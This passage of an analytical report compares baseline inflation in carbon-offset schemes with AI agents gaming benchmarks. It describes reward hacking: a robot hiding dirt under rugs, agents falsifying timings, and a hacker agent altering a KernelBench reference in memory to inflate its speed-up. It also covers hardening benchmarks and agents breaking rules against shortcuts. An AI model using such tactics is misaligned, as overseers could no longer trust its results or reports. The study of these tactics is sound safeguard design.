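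Srikanth and colleagues cite one episode as a sign of good behaviour, observing that the system repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. The scoring script crashed on all test cases whenever one failed, and a rewrite added a patch that fixed this. The repair may have been good behaviour, but the patch would also have raised the recorded score of the version that carried it, so an agent interested only in its score would have done the same.

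### Hiding the dirt

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated cleaning robot similar to Russell and Norvig's. The robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, of which four are dirty and one holds a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin, one load at a time, or cover it with a rug. A sensor counts the squares that do not look dirty, including those where a rug hides the dirt. During training, the robot earned reward when this count rose and lost reward when it fell, with extra guidance towards the dirt and the bin.

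After 500 episodes, the robot had a count of 23 out of a possible 24 but had not taken any dirt to the bin. The count starts at 20, and the robot had covered two squares, which accounts for only 22. It may have earned the last point by picking up a load of dirt and never delivering it, but Osei's tally records no such load, so one of the reported figures appears to be wrong. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main result, since the robot delivered nothing either way.

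Osei then trained a second robot with examples of honest cleaning and a penalty for covering dirt or still carrying it when the episode ended. It covered nothing and delivered two of the four loads. According to the paper, this robot also stopped abandoning dirt, but the paper's figures include one penalty for it. Since it covered nothing, it must have ended the episode still holding a load.

The first robot made the sensor register less dirt than remained, without changing the starting level. It couldn't have inflated the baseline, because none of its actions put dirt on the floor and the reward would have penalized it for doing so. The experiment shows that a simple learner can discover concealment without language or instructions. But it used a single fixed layout, chosen by a researcher who had deliberately made concealment easier than cleaning.

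### Raising the agent's own earlier use

The table sorts the cases by what the agent changed. Only a slowed reference and raised earlier use are baseline inflation.

| What the agent changes | Cases | How much evidence there is |
|---|---|---|
| It makes the reference look slower | Thaman's reconstructed example | A recurring pattern according to one researcher, but no count and no published log |
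| It falsifies the timing of its own result | METR's report on o3; three runs in *INFERENCEBENCH* | Documented runs from two groups; at most 11 of 180 runs in the only count |
| Its program is fast only in the test | Sakana AI; Zhao and colleagues; Srikanth and colleagues | Common, at 32% to 84% depending on the agent and definition, but an unknown share is deliberate |
| It hides what remains to be done | Osei | One trained robot on one layout |
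| It raises its own earlier use | None | No published test and no documented deployment |

There appears to be no published case of an AI agent wasting time, money, energy or computation to make a later saving look larger. This would be the closest parallel to the owner who ran her heaters all night and the paper mill that allegedly stopped its own generator. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that agents would not do it, because researchers have rarely given them the chance. In most speed-up tests, researchers supply the baseline and each run is independent, so an agent has no past use of its own to inflate.

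Some experiments come close to rewarding agents for inflating their own baselines. In Thaman's performance family, the agent times the original program at the first step and reports the improved speed at the last. It could record a slow starting time, but the grader ignores the agent's timings. In the self-improvement study, each adopted version of the agent became the one that later versions had to beat, which resembles a rolling baseline. But the system ranked versions by their score, not by how much they had improved, so holding back early would have earned nothing. Tian and Yang's penalty on running time also depended on their agent's own earlier results, but gave it little reason to inflate that baseline.

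Researchers could easily design a direct test by giving agents two similar jobs and paying a bonus for using less computation on the second than on the first. They would tell a randomly chosen half of the agents about the bonus before the first job, and the other half only after it. If the informed agents used more computation on the first job, the difference would measure padding, unless it was due to chance. At the $5 to $50 per run that Thaman paid for advanced models, 200 runs would cost between $1,000 and $10,000.

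There also appears to be no documented case of an AI agent, or a company selling one, that was promised a share of a customer's savings and raised the customer's costs first. Outsiders would have difficulty detecting this, since they would need to see the customer's earlier bills and know why those bills were high.

FERC's case against the consulting firm Competitive Energy Services is the nearest documented example. If FERC's contested findings are right, the firm was paid out of a client's recorded savings and helped that client inflate its baseline, but people planned and carried out the scheme, not an AI agent.

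## Rule changes: what has been tried against inflation

In November 2010, the CDM's advisers finished reviewing the HFC-23 rule and concluded that it could overestimate baselines, according to the CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)*. They found that some plants, but not all, had behaved as CDM Watch alleged, and they could not tell from their data which baselines were too high.

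Fourteen of the 19 plants reached their highest HCFC-22 output in the last year of the reference period, but the advisers considered this inconclusive evidence of inflated output limits because the market was growing. They also found that Chinese plants ran at only 60% to 70% of capacity in 2008, which counts against the World Bank's claim that plants stopped near their limits because they could make no more. AM0001 let operators measure the HFC-23 in their waste several times and report whichever result suited them. Some of the suspiciously steady waste ratios may therefore have come from selective reporting rather than from how operators ran the reactors.

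After the Board placed AM0001 on hold, plants in the middle of a crediting period could still collect credits under the old rule. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Massive climate subsidies for HFCs industry to continue* (2011) put total credits above 350 million by November 2011, up from 288 million in May.

### A waste ratio of 1%

In May 2011 the advisers offered the Board a choice of lowering the 3% ceiling to 1% or 1.4%. CDM Watch wanted 0.2%. The Board could not agree and postponed its decision, according to CDM Watch's *HFC-23 update* (2011). It adopted a revised rule on 25 November, according to the CDM Executive Board's *CDM EB 65 Press Highlights* (2011). The Environmental Investigation Agency reported that the revision cut the number of credits by two-thirds, which fits a reduction in the ceiling from 3% to 1%.

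The CDM Executive Board's *Draft revision to the approved baseline and monitoring methodology AM0001*, prepared for that meeting, gives the calculation. Leaving out the small emissions from running the burner, it is

$$\text{credits} = 11{,}700 \times \big[\min\{G,\; w \times \min(Q,\,\bar{Q})\} - (G - H)\big]$$

where $G$ is the HFC-23 a plant forms, $H$ is the amount it destroys, and $\bar{Q}$ is its average output over the three reference years instead of the highest. The ratio $w$ is 1% or the lowest ratio the production line has ever achieved, whichever is lower.

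The plant in the earlier example made 8,000, 9,000 and 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 in its reference years. If it now made 10,000 tonnes and formed 300 tonnes of HFC-23, the old rule would credit 290 tonnes, while the draft would credit 90 tonnes (1% of 9,000).

The term $G - H$ also changes the incentive. Under the old rule, the owner could burn 290 tonnes and release the other 10 without penalty. Under the draft, she loses 11,700 credits for each tonne she releases, so she has as much reason to burn the last tonne as the first, although the scheme credits her for less than a third of the total. Lowering the baseline reduces the lump sum but does not change the reward for each further reduction, provided she stays in the scheme.

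Whether she stays depends on the cost of burning. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Approaches for AM0001* put the cost of running a large plant's burner at $200,000 a year plus $0.01 per tonne of CO2-equivalent, or about $235,000 for this plant. A new burner would cost $8 million. Spreading that over ten years at 10% interest raises the annual cost to about $1.54 million. The panel used two credit prices, $7 and $2.50, the lower one to allow for owners who receive much less than the market price.

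| Rule | Credits a year | Income at $7 | Income at $2.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule (2.9% of 10,000 tonnes) | 3.39 million | $23.8 million | $8.5 million |
| 1% of 9,000 tonnes | 1.05 million | $7.4 million | $2.6 million |
| 0.2% of 9,000 tonnes | 0.21 million | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |

By this calculation, credits under even the 0.2% ceiling would cover the running costs of a plant that already had a burner, though not the cost of a new burner. Since the revision applied mostly or only to plants with burners, a 0.2% ceiling might not have lost any real reductions. But it left less room for credit prices to fall, and at $1 a credit, the owner would have lost money by keeping the burner on.

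CDM Watch argued for 0.2% mainly because the income from credits at 1%, even after tax, could still displace HCFC-22 production from cleaner factories. At 1%, a tonne of HCFC-22 earned 117 credits, worth €936 at €8 each, when the product itself sold for €1,626 in China. At 0.2%, the credits would have been worth €187. The draft defends 1% as roughly the lowest ratio that plants in developing countries had reported and verified. That is a reasonable estimate of what a very good plant would do without the scheme, but it doesn't address displaced production.

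The draft also discourages improvement below 1%. If the plant averaged 0.9% in a single month, its ceiling would fall permanently to 0.9%, and it would lose 105,300 credits in every later full year. A manager who foresaw this would keep the ratio at 1%, as managers had earlier kept it at their cut-offs. When a crediting period came up for renewal, the 1% default would drop to the lowest monthly average at any registered project. That provision is harder to game, because an owner who held the ratio at 1% would still face a lower default if another plant did better.

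The Board applied the revision only to renewals. At the same meeting, it renewed the credits of the Ulsan plant in South Korea under the old rule, backdated to January 2010. UNFCCC's *Project* (2012), the UN climate secretariat's record for the plant, shows 1,409,592 credits for the first half of 2011. The UNFCCC issued another 598,671 for the period ending 24 November, the day before the new rule. Seventeen months later, the European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits, so there was little time to see how well the 1% ceiling worked.

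### More credits for burning uncredited waste

Some factories had newer production lines that could not earn credits, and the Board wanted to reward them for burning the HFC-23 from those lines too. In September 2011 it asked its advisers to consider a ceiling of 1.2% for plants that did so. The higher ceiling would let a plant earn credits for two more tonnes of HFC-23, or 23,400 credits, for every 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 from its credited lines. The plant could claim these extra credits only if it burned at least two tonnes of HFC-23 from its uncredited lines.

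The CDM Methodologies Panel saw that this would create a new reason to make waste. In its example, a factory makes 30,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 on credited lines, so the higher ceiling is worth 702,000 credits. Its small uncredited line makes 2,000 tonnes at a 2% waste ratio, and burning that waste avoids only 468,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, so the factory doesn't qualify. It could qualify by producing more waste on the small line. The panel says a ratio of 2.5% would be sufficient, but by its own figures the ratio would have to be 3%.

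As a remedy, the draft required uncredited lines to make at least 20% of the factory's HCFC-22, both in 2011 and in each period for which the factory claimed the higher ceiling. Credited output is then at most four times uncredited output, so the uncredited lines match the extra credits if their waste is only $4 \times 0.2\% = 0.8\%$ of their output. Almost any line exceeds that in normal operation. At least one uncredited line also had to have started before 2011, so an owner with none could not build one to qualify. Any gas that escaped from uncredited lines counted against the credits.

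The panel estimated that the option could cut emissions by up to about 95 million tonnes a year after allowing for some 4.4 million extra credits. That upper figure assumes a waste ratio of 3% and that every uncredited line in the developing world was in the same factory as a credited one, though experts at the time could say only that at least five factories probably had both. The low end of the panel's range is zero. Still, the calculation shows that a scheme can achieve a real reduction by allowing a slightly higher baseline, if it ties the two together tightly enough. The Board's press summary of the November meeting doesn't mention the option.

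### Bans and payment for cost

The EU banned HFC-23 credits in its carbon market from May 2013, and New Zealand banned them in its own. At the Durban climate conference in December 2011, the EU and Australia said they would not accept credits from new HCFC-22 plants. CDM Watch (2012) reports that China and India, with support from Papua New Guinea, kept open the question of admitting new plants, but those plants stayed ineligible.

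A ban removes the incentive to inflate baselines, but it also ends payment for real reductions. The Environmental Investigation Agency reported that China had threatened to release all its HFC-23 unless the EU reversed its ban. By the atmospheric estimates above, HFC-23 emissions in 2014, after the credits ended, were about 2,700 tonnes higher than if the credited plants had kept burning the gas at their peak rate. At the scheme's conversion rate, that is over 30 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in one year. A lower payment, instead of none, would have prevented some of these emissions.

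*The Curious Case of HFC-23*, by the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), proposes paying plant owners the extra cost of destroying HFC-23 plus a reasonable return. The fund that helps developing countries comply with the Montreal Protocol already pays on this basis. The CDM could do the same by issuing only enough credits to cover that amount.

The Environmental Investigation Agency puts the cost of destroying HFC-23 at €0.17 per tonne of CO2 equivalent, so burning this plant's 300 tonnes of the gas would cost about €597,000. The plant could cover that by selling some 60,000 credits at €10 each, instead of 3.39 million. If it would otherwise have released all the gas, emissions would fall by about 3.45 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, even after buyers had used the 60,000 credits.

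Reimbursing the owner's costs removes most of her incentive to make extra waste, but she can then gain by overstating those costs, which she knows better than the fund does. Paying her a return on the equipment, rather than on each tonne burned, would avoid rewarding extra waste. NRDC also proposed making destruction a condition of operating any HCFC-22 plant. Governments have moved in this direction since 2015, but reported destruction does not match atmospheric measurements, so such rules also need independent checks on $A$.

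### Baselines under the Paris Agreement and for forests

The Article 6.4 mechanism, which succeeds the CDM, requires baselines below business as usual. Under the rules governments agreed in Glasgow in 2021, a method can set the baseline using the best available technology, the emissions of the best comparable activities, or past emissions adjusted downwards. In 2025, the mechanism's supervisory body adopted a more detailed baseline standard that increases the adjustment over time.

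An owner can't raise a benchmark that comes from other people's plants, but she can still raise her own past emissions before the scheme adjusts them downward. The owner in the theory section needs 100 units a year but uses 130 in the reference year. A 10% adjustment lowers her baseline to 117, so the scheme still pays her for 17 units she never saved. An honest owner who cuts her use from 100 to 90 gets a baseline of 90 and earns nothing. A downward adjustment therefore reduces the false saving, but unless it is large, it can hurt honest participants more than those who inflate.

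A cookstove or wind project can absorb much less tightening of its baseline than an HFC-23 plant could. The first project to receive the mechanism's credits was a cookstove project in Myanmar, and one project is not enough to test the adjustment.

Forest schemes have tried to limit developers' choice of method. In November 2023 Verra published a new method for projects that slow deforestation. Developers no longer pick their own reference area. Instead, Verra has recent deforestation mapped across a whole region and divides the expected loss among the region's forests according to their risk. This should remove the bias that Swinfield and colleagues found in the reference areas developers chose.

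When a regional total is divided among forests, one forest's baseline also can't rise unless another's falls. But errors cancel only if every owner joins, and adverse selection is a problem here too, because owners whose forests were allotted too small a share of the loss have reason to stay out. Crediting the region as a whole would avoid this, though a government with a rolling baseline would then face the ratchet effect that Banerjee and colleagues describe.

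A regional baseline can also be wrong for every project in the region at once, as it would have been in the Brazilian Amazon when the government tightened enforcement. Researchers will need several years of deforestation data before they can check the new baselines against similar forests outside the projects, as they did with the old ones.

### Repairing benchmarks for AI agents

Reforms are easier to test on AI benchmarks, because researchers can run the same attack before and after a change. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first asked three leading models to pass 1,968 tasks without doing the work. The models succeeded on 323, or 16%. The researchers then automated the repairs. A hacker agent looks for a way to cheat, and a fixer agent changes the scoring program to block it. A solver then attempts the task honestly,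 and the change is kept only if the solver still passes. Fixers can share repairs between tasks, and the hacker can read the scoring code.

One of the researchers' hacking agents inflated a baseline. It was working on KernelBench, a set of tasks that score code for graphics processors by its speed-up over a reference program. The agent worked out that slowing the reference would also raise its score, so it found the reference program in the computer's memory and altered it to do needless calculations before each timed run. This produced a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. The case is better evidence than Thaman's reconstructed example, but it shows only that agents can inflate a reference, not that they tend to. The researchers had told the agent to cheat and shown it the scoring code, and no agent used the trick in 49 attempts on the same task without the code.

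The table gives the share of cheating attempts that succeeded and of honest attempts that passed.

| Benchmark and attempt | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, published tricks (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, attacker's own ideas (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, attacker's own ideas (Claude Opus 4.7) | 61% | 0% |
| KernelBench, honest solutions (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 98% | 98% |
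| Terminal Bench, published tricks (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, attacker's own ideas (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, honest solutions (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench results are weaker than they look. Zhong and colleagues collected the attacks once, for a single task, and scored the same programs against each repaired version. The 0% therefore means that the old attacks stopped working, and is little evidence of how the new defences would hold up against an attacker who studies them. Their own hacker, which could read the code, was still finding new exploits when the 14 rounds ended.

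The final repaired version also rejected every honest solution. To save effort, the researchers had replaced the KernelBench solver with a fixed reference solution that never used the standard way of submitting custom code, so the fixers blocked that method along with the exploits. The researchers then had a fixer relax two of the defences, including a form of process isolation. This brought the honest pass rate back to 98% without letting the old attacks through.

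Terminal Bench, which tests agents on varied command-line tasks, used a live solver. After the repairs, attackers with their own ideas succeeded less than half as often, but the share of honest attempts that the scoring program rejected rose by 11 percentage points. In one case it began to reject solutions that changed the mathematical objective for legitimate reasons. A stricter carbon baseline has the same drawback when it drives out owners with real reductions to sell.

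For speed-up scores, the most relevant fix was to run the reference and the agent's program as separate processes, so that the agent's code could not easily reach the reference. This is like a meter that the factory owner can't open. Zhong and colleagues report only the combined effect of this and other changes.

### Telling agents not to cheat

A cheaper reform is to forbid the behaviour. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, tested this with three artificial prediction tasks. In one, many rows of data come from the same source, such as a customer or device, and the same sources appear in both the training data and the public test. An agent can look up a source's past values instead of learning to predict them, which raises its public score but fails on a hidden test with new sources. None of the tasks involves a baseline, so the experiment is evidence about rules in general.

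Seven agents did 180 runs each, and half of those runs included an added rule that warned against such shortcuts. Two AI judges decided whether each final result was reward hacking. The average reward-hacking rate fell from 60.2% without the rule to 54.0% with it. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, falling from 62.2% to 37.8%. The other six agents' rates fell by about three points on average, though DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%.

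The rates with the rule are more troubling. An agent told only to maximise the public score could argue that it had done so, but in the half of the runs that included an explicit rule, the agents broke it more often than not. In runs that both judges flagged, six of the seven agents recognised the problem at least 88% of the time. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it didn't help either, with 56.3% of those runs flagged against 55.6% without the request. Prasad and colleagues conclude that neither measure is reliable, though the result for GPT-5.4 suggests that a rule is worth including where it has no downside.

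### Safeguards compared

Some safeguards change how the payment is calculated, so they don't depend on voluntary compliance. Only a few have been tested. The support for symmetric charges, as for the self-reported baselines proposed for electricity customers, is a proof under simplifying assumptions.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it leaves open | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference period that closes before anyone announces the scheme | Wasting more to raise the baseline | Choice of method, false records, adverse selection; extra waste later if the baseline depends on output | Partly tested: HFC-23 plants show little sign of inflated waste ratios in the reference period, but one can't rule out inflated output in 2003 and 2004 |
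| Outside reference | Raising one's own past use | Picking the job with the easiest reference; adverse selection | In use for AI agents and some offsets; no direct comparison with baselines from participants' own past |
| Separate measurement | Slowing the reference program, false clocks or meters | Real waste in the reference period; programs that are fast only in the test | Tested on AI benchmarks, but only alongside other repairs; Zhong and colleagues give no separate rate for slowed references |
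| Charging for increases at the rate paid for reductions | Repeated cycles of waste and saving | A high starting level; little reason to save early | Argued, with a proof |
| Baseline set below expected use | No form completely; it shrinks the payment for all of them | Inflation that exceeds the adjustment; honest participants may leave | Modelled for 12 HFC-23 plants, where burning was unusually cheap; the Paris version is too new to judge |
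| Plain cost term, with no baseline | Every form of baseline inflation | Quitting early; under-reporting current use | Tested for saving computation in Atari games; its immunity to inflation follows from the formula |
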